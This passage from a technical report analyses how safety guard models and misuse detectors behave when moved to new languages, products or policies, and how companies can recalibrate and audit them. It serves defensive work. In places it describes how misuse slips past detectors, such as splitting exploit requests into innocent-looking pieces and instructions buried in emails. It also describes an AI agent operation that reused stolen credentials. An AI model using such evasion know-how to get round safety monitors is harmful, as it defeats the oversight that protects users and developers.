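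PolyGuard caught 85% of toxic messages in an English collection, 84% in a Portuguese one and 46% in a collection of Thai tweets, although Thai was one of its training languages. The collections may define toxicity differently, but training a detector on a language doesn't guarantee that it will catch most toxic messages in that language.

The translations seem to have been good. Kumar and colleagues asked people to judge a sample of sentences before and after translation, and the two labels nearly always matched. But a translated test measures whether a detector can handle an English speaker's request in Polish, and contains none of the slang, local references or mixed languages that Polish users might type. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *BabelSafe* that the law differs between countries, so even an accurately translated example can carry the wrong label. They built a test in 13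 language settings directly from local regulations, but language models wrote its examples, so it still isn't a sample of what people type.

*Bielik Guard* (2026) reports that multilingual guards wrongly flagged 16–17% of real Polish prompts by their own policies, or about one harmless prompt in six. The paper also presents a competing Polish detector. Its test has no English comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the error was due to language. It also couldn't measure missed misuse, because annotators read only the prompts that at least one detector had flagged.

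### Models that refused less in English

AI models can be less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent harmful prompts in ten languages to 61 model configurations (combinations of a model and its settings). The share of unsafe answers was highest in English for 22 of them: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22% of the prompts in English and 12% in Bengali, and failure to understand the question explained very little of the difference.

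The study measured whether models refused harmful requests, not whether a separate detector flagged them, despite the word "guardrails" in its title. A model could refuse a Bengali request that the company's detector misses, or answer an English one that the detector catches. The company would have to test the two separately, because in a language where the model refuses reliably, it would see few harmful answers and might not notice that the detector had stopped working.

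## How much can be repaired with local data?

A company whose detector fails in a new language or product doesn't always have to build another one. It can reset the threshold, correct for a different prevalence of misuse, recalibrate the scores, rewrite the policy given to a guard model, or retrain the detector. The first three barely change how the detector ranks activity, so they help little if it no longer scores misuse above harmless activity.

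### A new threshold from local harmless traffic

To reset a threshold, the company repeats the quantile calculation from the second section on a random sample of harmless conversations from the new deployment. The sample size determines how close the real false positive rate will be to the target. For a target rate α and n conversations, the standard error is about √(α(1 − α)/n).

| Harmless conversations in the sample | Standard error, 5% target | Standard error, 1% target |
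|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |
| 3,000 | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |

With 200 prompts and a 5% target, the real rate will usually be between 2% and 8%. The same sample is nearly useless for a 1% target, because just two prompts determine the threshold.

Confirming a very low false positive rate takes a much larger sample. Suppose a detector flags none of 3,000 harmless conversations. If its true false positive rate were 0.1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so the test only shows that the rate is probably below 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. A detector that passed this test could still produce up to 1,000 false flags a day in a product with a million harmless conversations daily.

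Reviewers only need to read the highest-scoring conversations in the sample, because the threshold depends only on the harmless ones among them. To set a threshold that flags about 1% of harmless conversations, they can read a sample of 3,000 in order from the highest score until they have found 30 harmless ones. If 1 in 1,000 conversations is misuse, they will probably read fewer than 35.

If the harmless sample consisted of conversations that the old threshold had cleared, it would leave out the harmless conversations with the highest scores, and the new threshold would be too low. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *ConformalGuard* that confirmed harmless examples are rarely a random sample.

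In experiments with an email classifier, using local mail to set the threshold brought the share of legitimate mail flagged close to the 1% target. A threshold based on Enron's legitimate mail flagged 2.1% of the legitimate mail in SpamAssassin's public collection, while one based on mail from that collection flagged 1.1%. The test used only 801 messages, so these rates amount to about 17 and 9 false flags.

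Resetting a detector's threshold using a sample of local harmless traffic relies on future harmless traffic resembling that sample, and it doesn't guarantee that the detector will still catch misuse. For example, Tehabsim and colleagues' MTK detector caught far fewer attacks after they reset its threshold.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

Sometimes misuse becomes more or less common but otherwise stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays. It flags about 0.1% of patients in summer and 5% in January. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, a hospital can work out how common it has become without new diagnoses.

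The calculation uses the confusion table from the source deployment. Flags come from both misuse and harmless activity, so

share flagged = p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR,

where p is the new prevalence. Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose a detector caught 75% of misuse and flagged 1% of harmless conversations in the source deployment, and it flags 1.74% of all conversations in a new product. The estimated prevalence of misuse in the new product is (0.0174 − 0.01)/(0.75 − 0.01), or 1%.

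The company can then correct the detector's probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a formula that amounts to this when there are two classes:

corrected odds = original odds × (new odds of misuse / odds of misuse in training)

If half the training examples were misuse and the detector gives a conversation a 90% chance of being misuse, the original odds are 9 to 1. If only 1% of conversations in the new deployment are misuse, the odds before seeing the detector's output are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. A company that blocks anything above 50% would block this conversation before the correction but not after it.

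Saerens and colleagues also give a method for estimating the new prevalence from the detector's probabilities. It starts with the training prevalence, adjusts each conversation's probability to match that prevalence, takes the average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. Suppose a detector trained on data that was half misuse gives four conversations probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimate goes from 50% to 32.5%, then 25.5%, and settles at about 20%. A reliable estimate would need hundreds of conversations or more.

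In tests by Saerens and colleagues on artificial data, one class made up half of the training examples but only 10% of the new data. The repeated method estimated this share at 14.7%, and the confusion table put it at 18.1%. The repeated method raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achievable with the true share. On real diabetes data, accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. When the share had not changed, the correction made accuracy very slightly worse, so they recommend testing for a change first.

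None of these tests used a prevalence below 10%, and misuse is usually far rarer. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1% and the detector's false positive rate in the new product is 1.1%, not the 1% assumed in the formula. The formula then gives a prevalence of 0.23%, more than twice the truth. If the false positive rate is 0.9%, the estimate is negative. At this prevalence, a company would need to know its local false positive rate extremely precisely, which would mean labelling a lot of local traffic anyway.

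### When more than prevalence has changed

Both methods assume that misuse and harmless activity each look the same in the two deployments. The next table uses the bell-curve detector from earlier sections, with a true prevalence of 1% in every row.

| What is different in the new product | Share flagged | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Only prevalence | 1.7% | 1% |
| Misuse is also harder to detect (37% detected instead of 75%) | 1.4% | 0.5% |
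| All scores are also one point higher (9% false positives) | 10% | 12% |

The middle row is the most worrying. That product has as much misuse as the one in the row above, but the new kind of misuse scores lower, so the company would think it had half as much as it really does and might relax its checks.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a way to test the assumption. The company reweights its source examples to match the estimated prevalence, then compares them with the new traffic. If the two still look different, something besides prevalence has changed. But when 99.9% of traffic is harmless, the company will learn very little about the misuse from this comparison.

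*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* describes a more flexible method, which divides each class into subclasses and lets their shares change separately. It could adapt a detector to a product that has more phishing and less malware than before, provided the training data contained both. It can't estimate the share of a kind of misuse that was missing from the training data. Unlabelled data can also make a detector worse, as it did for some of Mojdeh's spam filters.

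### Turning scores into probabilities

A detector is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that 80% of the conversations it scores at 0.8 are misuse. Researchers often measure miscalibration with expected calibration error. They group verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each group, and average the gaps. If a detector is 95% confident in 100 verdicts and gets 80 right, and 60% confident in another 100 and gets 55 right, the gaps are 15 and 5 points and the calibration error is 10 points.

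Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* and found that they tend to be overconfident. Even WildGuard, the best calibrated of those that judge prompts, had an average calibration error of 14.4%. It classified prompts containing jailbreaks well, with an F1 of 0.93, but its calibration error on them was 35%.

Temperature scaling reduces overconfidence with a single number, T. It divides the log-odds of each probability by T:

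ln(q/(1 − q)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) / T,

where p is the old probability and q the new one. With T = 2, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and 0.5 stays at 0.5. No value of T can move a probability from one side of 0.5 to the other. Platt scaling adds a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down, so it can.

The second number in Platt scaling can reduce calibration error much further. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies small models that are nearly always confident but often wrong. For one model answering science questions, temperature scaling lowered the calibration error from 69% to 26%, while Platt scaling lowered it to 3%.

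Isotonic regression is even more flexible. It fits a step function that turns scores into probabilities, requiring only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. With few labelled examples, it may fit chance patterns in the data. It also gives all scores on the same step the same probability, which leaves a company fewer places to put a threshold. In the study of small models, it reduced an average of 20 distinct confidence levels to about five. *UCCI* (2026), which covers a system that sends difficult queries to a larger model, reports a calibration error of 12% without scaling, 8% with temperature scaling and 3% with isotonic regression. Those figures come from the calibration set itself, which favours the more flexible method.

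The broadest test on guard models is *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026. It covers 18 guards and ten collections of harmful and harmless text. Scaling reduced the guards' calibration errors from between 6% and 28% to below 2.5% in most cases.

Scaling needs labelled examples of both misuse and harmless use, and the labels should be local. Suppose a company calibrates its detector on data that is half misuse, so that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of misuse. In a product where 1% of conversations are misuse, the same score means a chance of about 4%, even if nothing else has changed.

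Temperature and Platt scaling also can't fix a bad ranking, because they keep all items in the same order. If the company flags the highest-scoring 1% of harmless traffic, it will flag the same conversations before and after scaling. Scaling helps when someone uses the score as a probability, for example to decide which cases are uncertain enough for a second opinion.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal calibration is a slightly more cautious way of setting a threshold from harmless examples, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. For each new item, it calculates

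p-value = (1 + number of sample items scoring at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of harmless items in the sample. With a 1% target, the detector flags items with a p-value of 0.01 or less. Suppose the sample has 999 harmless conversations and four of them score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005, so the detector flags the new conversation.

If the new conversation is harmless and comes from the same source as the sample, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so its chance of ranking in the top ten is 1%. This holds for any detector, however bad, because the calculation depends only on ranks. A 1% target requires at least 99 harmless examples, since with fewer, even the highest possible score has a p-value above 0.01.

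The guarantee is an average over many possible samples, so a company with one small sample can still exceed the target false positive rate. When Bista and colleagues used samples of 100 emails and a 1% target, the false positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With 1,000 emails, the minimum they recommend, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

Bista and colleagues also found that conformal thresholds worked better for language models that give only a few distinct scores. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, used just 11 values when they asked it for the probability that an email was phishing. An ordinary threshold aimed at 1% false positives gave 4%, and temperature scaling and isotonic regression did no better. The conformal threshold gave 0.8%, but detection fell from 94% to 88%. For GPT-4o, it lowered detection from 89% to 56%, and they would not use that version.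 Ordinary thresholds set at the right values could have given the same results, so the method's advantage is in choosing among the few available settings.

The guarantee weakens when the new traffic differs from the sample. If 5% of harmless conversations in a new product are of an unfamiliar kind that always scores high, a 1% false positive rate could rise to about 6%. Conformal methods can be adapted using unlabelled target data, but their guarantees then depend on a limit to how much the data has changed. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) develops such a method for image classifiers. It partly offsets the effect of the change, but the classifier has to list more possible labels for each image, which makes its answers vaguer.

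A test on question answering shows how much difference local examples can make. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) let a model decline questions when it was unsure. Their thresholds had to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers it gave, with 95% confidence. They moved an open Llama model from one set of multiple-choice questions to another and varied the number of labelled examples from the new set.

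| Labelled examples from the new set | Questions the model answered |
|---|---|
| None (old threshold) | 29% |
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 500 | 70% |

With 25 examples, the model answered no questions, because 25 correct answers in a row are still compatible with an error rate of 11%. Ruling out an error rate of 10% takes 29 correct answers in a row. Adding the old examples to the 500 new ones made the model do worse, and it answered only 42% of questions. For two other models, the old threshold allowed no answers.

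When Salem and colleagues changed only the prompt, telling a Qwen model to reason before answering, its error rate at the old threshold rose to 20%, twice the limit. A new threshold reduced the error rate to 7%, but the model then answered 36% of questions instead of 67%.

A single threshold can also fail when only the mix of traffic changes. When hard questions made up half of the test instead of a third, the Qwen model exceeded the error limit in 47% of trials. Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions prevented this. Part of the effect came from using the model's own confidence to classify questions as hard, but the failure rate was still 31% when another model was used to classify them. A company with traffic in several languages could similarly set a threshold for each, but it would then need a sample from each language.

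### Rewriting the policy

None of these repairs changes what counts as misuse. If the new product allows something the old one banned, such as exploit development by approved testers, the company needs a detector that applies different rules.

Some guard models read a written policy along with each conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models of this kind, which reason about whether content breaks the developer's policy before giving a verdict. The developer can read this reasoning, find where the model misunderstood the policy, and change the wording. Rewording the policy needs no training examples, but the developer still needs labelled local cases to check whether the new wording works.

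OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave the models several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger model got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they were built from. A model can score this low even if it is usually right about each policy. If it judged each of ten policies correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right in only about 48% of cases.

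OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples could still do better than these models. Reasoning about every conversation also takes a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's product launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of the total.

### Do guard models really follow the policy?

Rewriting a policy only works if the guard model uses it. Sadhu and colleagues found that one guard model that reads a policy hardly ever changed its verdict when they reversed the rule. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, looked for the same problem by comparing guard models with the general models they were built from, each given the relevant policy in its prompt. The table shows F1 on a general safety policy, similar to those the guards had trained on, and on an unfamiliar policy for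 financial services.

| Model | General safety policy | Financial policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Its general counterpart | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Its general counterpart | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Its general counterpart | 0.83 | 0.86 |

A wrong threshold could explain some of Llama Guard's low score, as it did for Qwen3Guard in Sadhu and colleagues' tests, but it probably isn't the main reason. On the financial policy, Llama Guard and its general counterpart had almost the same precision (0.80 and 0.79), but Llama Guard caught only 55% of violations, compared with 83% for the general model. Lowering Llama Guard's threshold would catch more violations but would probably also reduce its precision.

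Liu, Baldini and colleagues suspect that the guards memorised which requests were bad instead of learning to apply a policy. Their remedy, Augmented Policy Training, varies the policy during training in two ways:

- Category deletion removes between one and five kinds of harm from the policy. If the request was harmful, at least one category that it violates stays in, and the guard has to name only the violations that remain.
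- Guideline editing uses a language model to rewrite the policy so that a previously harmless request now breaks it, and changes the label to match.

The same request can then be allowed under one policy and forbidden under another, so the guard has to use the policy to classify both cases correctly. The next table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning, again using F1.

| Model and training | General safety policy | Financial policy |
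|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B, no guard training | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Llama, Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Gemma, 2B, no guard training | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Gemma, Augmented Policy Training | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The small Llama model did as well on the financial policy as Granite-Guardian, which is eight times its size. For Gemma, the method only undid the damage from ordinary fine-tuning. On another collection, which mixes familiar and unfamiliar harms, Gemma caught 57% of harmful requests with the method, compared with 74% before any guard training.

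Llama's F1 reached 0.83 only with both guideline editing and category deletion. Category deletion alone gave 0.77. Guideline editing alone gave 0.67, because the guard flagged every violation but also a great many harmless requests. Duplicating the original training examples lowered F1 to 0.67, so the gain didn't come simply from having more examples.

The method may help less when a new policy is more permissive. The guideline edits only turn harmless requests into forbidden ones, and category deletion always leaves a harmful request with at least one violation. The guard therefore gets no examples of requests that break the standard policy but are allowed under a looser one, which are the kind the penetration tester's product needs.

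### Retraining, or sending cases to a stronger model

If the detector can't recognise the local misuse at all, the most direct repair is for the company to retrain it on local labels, but this requires real examples of that misuse. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, reviewers who label 10,000 random conversations will find about ten. They could find more by reviewing only flagged conversations, but then the training data would lack whatever the old detector missed, such as the gift-card fraud in the payments example. Worldline dealt with scarce labels by combining a model from the source country with one trained on data from both countries.

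Retraining a detector on one deployment's data may improve it there but make it worse elsewhere. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Gemma's F1 on the safety policy it was trained on but lowered it on the financial policy. The loss was much greater when Gemma had to name the rule a request broke, with F1 on the financial policy falling from 0.19 to 0.01. A company that retrains a detector for one product should therefore keep the old one for its other products or test the new one on all of them.

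It may be easier to keep the detector and send uncertain cases to a stronger one. Lee, Lee and colleagues observe in *SafeRoute* that a small guard model handles many prompts reliably and only a small fraction need a larger one. In *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails*, a cascade from a 2-billion-parameter guard to an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy at 55% lower cost. If the larger guard costs four times as much per prompt, the cascade sent it about a fifth of the prompts.

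A cascade only works if the small detector's scores are uncertain when it is wrong, which may no longer be true in a new deployment. Biswas's detectors gave a very low attack probability to most of the attacks they missed, so a cascade would have cleared those attacks without sending them to the larger model. Kramár and colleagues' combination of a probe and a language model has the same weakness. A company can check for this by also sending the larger model a random sample of confidently cleared conversations.

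Operators should also test on local data whether the more expensive model performs better. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares a guard that reasons before giving a verdict with LeanGuard, a classifier about a third of its size that only outputs a label. LeanGuard was as accurate overall and caught far more misuse when the false positive rate was kept low. In the paper's tests, reasoning changed the guard's initial judgment in only about 5% of cases and made it about 100 times as expensive to run. Reasoning helped much more in Sadhu and colleagues' tests, where the right verdict depended on the details of a rule.

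For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI instead uses small, fast classifiers to find conversations on the subject, and then a reasoning model to apply the detailed policy. The classifiers only have to recognise the subject, so a change in what is allowed affects only the reasoning model. This arrangement seems good for the penetration tester's product, as long as the reasoning model is told that the tester has authorisation.

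### Which repair suits which change?

The amounts of data in this table are rough guides.

| Change in the new deployment | Repairs that can address it | Local data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic scores higher or lower | Reset the threshold, or use a conformal one | 1,000 to 3,000 harmless conversations, with reviewers checking the highest scores |
| Misuse becomes more or less common | Correct the probabilities, then reconsider the threshold | Unlabelled traffic if misuse is common, labelled traffic if it is rare |
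| Scores no longer match real probabilities | Platt scaling, or isotonic regression with plenty of labels | Labelled misuse and harmless conversations |
| The mix of known kinds of misuse changes | Estimate the share of each kind, or retrain with new weights | Unlabelled traffic, plus some labels to check the result |
| New kinds of misuse appear | Retrain, or use a stronger model if the detector is unsure about them | Labelled examples of the new misuse |
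| The rules on what is allowed change | Rewrite the policy if the guard follows it, otherwise retrain | Labelled borderline cases, or thousands of labels for retraining |
| Inputs become longer or take a new form | Retrain on such inputs, or change how the detector combines its scores | Realistic inputs, with misuse placed in different parts |
| The detector sees less information | Supply the missing facts, such as a customer's authorisation; a new threshold can't replace them | Labelled cases that depend on those facts |
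| Offenders adapt to the rule | Retrain repeatedly | A steady supply of newly discovered misuse |

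## How would anyone notice that a transferred rule had stopped working?

A company will reset a threshold or retrain a detector only if it knows something is wrong. False flags bring complaints, but missed misuse goes unnoticed because nobody opens the conversation or reports it. As in payment fraud, the company's labels come mostly from flagged items, and precision can rise while the share of misuse detected falls.

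### Reading unflagged conversations at random

The most direct check is to read some of the conversations that the detector cleared. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations in a new product is misuse and the transferred detector catches half of it. About 1 in 20,000 unflagged conversations is then missed misuse, which comes to 50 a day in a product with a million daily conversations. The chance that a random audit finds at least one is

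1 − (1 − m)ⁿ,

where m is the share of unflagged conversations that are misuse and n is the number that reviewers read. With m at 1/20,000 and n at 10,000, the chance is 39%. At two minutes per conversation, one reviewer would need about eight weeks for this audit and would probably find nothing.

Finding no misses would also be weak evidence that the detector works. If the detector still caught 75% of misuse, as it did in the source deployment, the same audit would have a 22% chance of finding a miss. If it caught only 50%, the company would have to read about 60,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding even one miss. The company would have to read roughly 360,000 for an 80% chance of noticing that detection had fallen from 75% to 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

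Audits work much better when failures are common. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, tested language models that classify network traffic in two steps, first by general type and then by the exact attack. At least one step failed on about 7% of inputs, more than a thousand times the rate of misses in the example above. With audits of 109 cases on one dataset and 397 on another, Li could guarantee only that the average failure rate was below 12.4%. Audits of 1,376 and 3,500 cases lowered this limit to 8.6%.

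### Reading more of the suspicious ones

Reviewers can find more misses by sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold. They can then estimate the total number of misses by weighting each one they find by 1 divided by the chance that its conversation was sampled. The table shows an invented day with a million unflagged conversations, 50 misses and enough time to read 10,000 conversations.

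| Score | Unflagged conversations | Misses among them | Conversations read | Misses found, on average | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 30 | 5,000 | 15 | 2 |
| Medium | 90,000 | 10 | 3,000 | 0.33 | 30 |
| Low | 900,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.02 | 450 |

This audit finds about 15 misses on average, compared with 0.5 for a purely random one. The weighted total also averages the correct 50 (30 + 10 + 10), but the low-scoring misses make it erratic. About 98% of the time, reviewers find no low-scoring miss, so the total omits all ten. The rest of the time, they find one, which adds 450 to the total.

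This method does worse than random sampling if the detector gives low scores to the misuse it misses, as Biswas's prompt-injection detectors did. If all 50 misses have low scores, the chance of finding at least one falls from 39% to about 10%, because reviewers spend most of their time on conversations with higher scores. A company that has just moved a detector should therefore use a good part of its audit to check low-scoring conversations. It could also select some conversations for reasons unrelated to the score, such as an unusually long input.

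### Planting known cases

Instead of searching for rare misuse, a company can plant some itself. Staff write or collect known examples of misuse, send them through the new product from test accounts, and count how many the detector flags. If it flagged 150 of 200 cases in the source deployment but flags only 100 of 200 in the target, detection has fallen from 75% to 50%. The standard error of the second figure is about 3.5 percentage points, so 200 planted cases can reveal a drop that a random audit would need hundreds of thousands of conversations to detect.

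Planted cases are also useful for rules that never fire, like most of the intrusion rules that Vermeer and colleagues studied. One planted attack per rule would show whether the rule still works.

The main weakness of planted cases is that staff can plant only misuse they have thought of. The cases also have to look like traffic in the new deployment. A short exploit request copied from the chatbot would not show how the detector handles the same request inside a codebase. And if developers keep tuning the detector until it catches the planted cases, its score on them will overstate how well it does on real misuse.

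### Outside reports and parallel rules

Victims, security firms and the police sometimes report misuse to a company, including misuse that its detector missed. Suppose such reports lead the company to 40 accounts that it confirms were misusing its product, and its detector had flagged 12 of them. That suggests a detection rate of 30%, if the reported cases are typical of all misuse. They usually aren't, because people report harm that they notice, often months later. People whose bank accounts are emptied soon complain, but nobody may report a user who asked how to make a pathogen. Outside reports are still valuable because they don't depend on the detector's scores, so they can reveal a kind of misuse that nobody at the company had considered.

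Running two rules on the same traffic shows which catches more misuse without requiring anyone to find all of it. The company lets one rule block requests and only records what the other would have done. Suppose the transferred rule and a locally retrained one disagree on 1,600 of a million conversations. Reviewers read these and find 10 cases of misuse that only the transferred rule caught and 30 that only the retrained rule caught, so the retrained rule catches 20 more. The comparison can't give either rule's detection rate, because reviewers never see the misuse that both missed.

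### Warning signs that need no labels

All of these checks require someone to establish the truth about individual cases. A company can track other figures automatically, starting with the number of flags. In the second section's invented example, the drop in flags was obvious when every score fell by one point. But the number of flags depends mostly on harmless conversations. If the detector in that example's source deployment stopped catching any misuse and harmless scores stayed the same, flags would fall only from about 1,065 to 990, a drop that could easily be due to a quiet weekend.

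Score distributions contain more information. The population stability index, a drift statistic common in credit scoring, divides scores into bands and compares the share of traffic in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

| Score | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.30 | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| 0.30 to 0.69 | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| 0.70 or more | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
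| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.062 |

A common rule of thumb treats a total below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. The change here is minor by that standard, even though a detector with a threshold of 0.70 now flags twice as many conversations. The index gives little weight to changes in bands with little traffic, and a misuse detector's threshold usually falls in such a band. A company should therefore also track the share of traffic just above and just below its threshold.

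The index responds strongly when all scores move together. With narrow bands, a one-point shift in the bell-curve example would give an index of about 1 whether scores rose or fell, so the index would detect the silent failure as clearly as the loud one.

Another sign is a change in how often two detectors disagree. If a probe and a guard model disagreed on 2% of conversations before the move and disagree on 6% after it, at least one is behaving differently. This works best if the detectors use different methods. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, the perplexity baseline caught many of the SAA jailbreaks that MTK missed, so disagreements would have pointed reviewers to those attacks. But this check can't reveal mistakes that the detectors share, and Biswas's three detectors mostly made the same mistake on instructions buried in emails.

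### When every answer looks implausible

The most dramatic label-free warning is in Li's study. Some classifiers produce a conformal prediction set, which lists every label plausible enough for a given item. Labelled examples from the source deployment are used to set the plausibility threshold so that the list contains the correct label a chosen share of the time. If no label meets the threshold, the list is empty.

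Li trained six open language models to sort network traffic into five categories: normal, denial of service, probing, attacks on login credentials, and exploitation. On familiar data, about 4% of the models' lists of possible categories were empty. Li then ran models trained and calibrated on one dataset on the other, in both directions, for a total of 12 tests of 2,000 inputs each. Between 96% and 100% of the lists were empty, and none contained the right label.

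The models had given probabilities close to 1 on familiar data, so calibration had set a very high threshold for listing a label. One model listed a label only if its probability was at least 0.988, but on the new traffic it never gave the right label more than 0.866. An operator could see the empty lists without waiting for anyone to label the traffic.

Empty lists are a good sign that the data has changed but a poor measure of how much accuracy has fallen. Gemma-2 9B's top guess was right 78% of the time in one direction, where 100% of its lists were empty, and 0.6% of the time in the other, where 96% were empty. An operator looking only at empty lists would have concluded that the model worked slightly better in the second direction. Li tested an extreme change, from one whole dataset to another, so empty lists might be much less common in a new product whose traffic is only somewhat different.

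The warning also depends on the model becoming less confident. If a detector gives a disguised attack a 99% chance of being harmless, it will usually list "harmless" as the only label and raise no alarm.

### New misuse in unchanged traffic

All of these signs can miss a new kind of misuse in otherwise unchanged traffic. Suppose 1 in 20,000 conversations used to be an exploit request that scored above 0.70, and the same people now ask for one innocent-looking component at a time, in requests that score below 0.30. With the old shares in the table above as the baseline, this change would raise the stability index by about 0.00000005. Flag volume would hardly change, two detectors could agree that the new requests were harmless, and the prediction sets would look normal. The company would need an audit, an outside report or a planted case resembling the new requests to discover the misuse.

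Drift statistics can also raise alarms when nothing is wrong with the detector. A school holiday, for example, changes how people shop without necessarily making a fraud model worse. The statistics are best used to decide where reviewers should look first, not as a substitute for review.

### Detecting misuse without reading the content

Reviewers can check whether a transferred rule still works only if they have access to the conversations. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI introduced arrangements in which automated systems check business customers' conversations but the companies' staff normally can't read them.

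Under zero data retention, a developer doesn't keep a customer's prompts and replies after processing them. Safety systems could check each request as it arrived, but not connect it with earlier ones. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. To catch such patterns, Anthropic began keeping data for 30 days with its model Fable 5, but many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that hard to accept.

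OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September and opened a public beta on 23 November. The table compares them.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are stored | In the customer's own cloud account | On infrastructure the customer controls, or at OpenAI, encrypted with the customer's keys |
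| Who sees a flag | The customer's security team | The customer, who gets the full alert, and OpenAI, which gets a limited signal |
| What returns to the developer | A report from the customer's security team | The alert's category and severity, plus any content the customer chooses to share |

When Anthropic's system finds a threat, it creates a Safety Case, which, according to Pogorelec, contains no prompts or responses. The security team can fetch the case from its cloud storage or through an API, then investigate using the conversations the team holds. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays in the provider's environment.

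OpenAI's system has several exceptions. Human reviewers still see images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases. OpenAI's API documentation also describes Safety Retention, which the company can impose on particular customers, with notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI staff may then read content that classifiers have flagged.

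### The case for keeping the developer out

The privacy argument for these arrangements is strong. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged material, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain people may see. Anthropic points out that the customer's own staff are already trained and cleared to read them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali argues that encryption and related techniques can give stronger guarantees than a written policy alone, because outsiders can audit them.

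There is also a safety argument for monitoring across requests, which should catch more misuse than judging each request separately, even if the developer never reads any of the text. Judging requests separately is the realistic alternative for a bank that would otherwise insist on zero data retention.

The drawback is that the customer has to do more of the investigation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that verifying alerts is the hard part of OpenAI's approach, and that the burden of forensic work has moved to the customer. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such designs.

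### Do verdicts reach the developer?

Suppose a bank's traffic produces 200 severe cybersecurity alerts in a month. The alerts could come from an intruder using stolen credentials or from the bank's own penetration testers. They would have the same category and severity in either case, so the developer would need the bank's verdicts on them to know whether its detector was working.

Abdullahi (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't say in its announcement whether these reports include a verdict on every flag, or whether it uses them to adjust thresholds. Pogorelec writes that Anthropic doesn't use the conversations themselves to train models or classifiers, but this doesn't establish what happens to the verdicts.

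According to OpenAI's announcement, customers can choose to share information to appeal a decision, explain legitimate activity or support an investigation into verified abuse. The announcement doesn't mention customers routinely reporting whether alerts were correct. If OpenAI relied on appeals, it would hear mainly about false alerts, since a customer whose alert was correct has nothing to appeal, and the detector would look less precise than it is.

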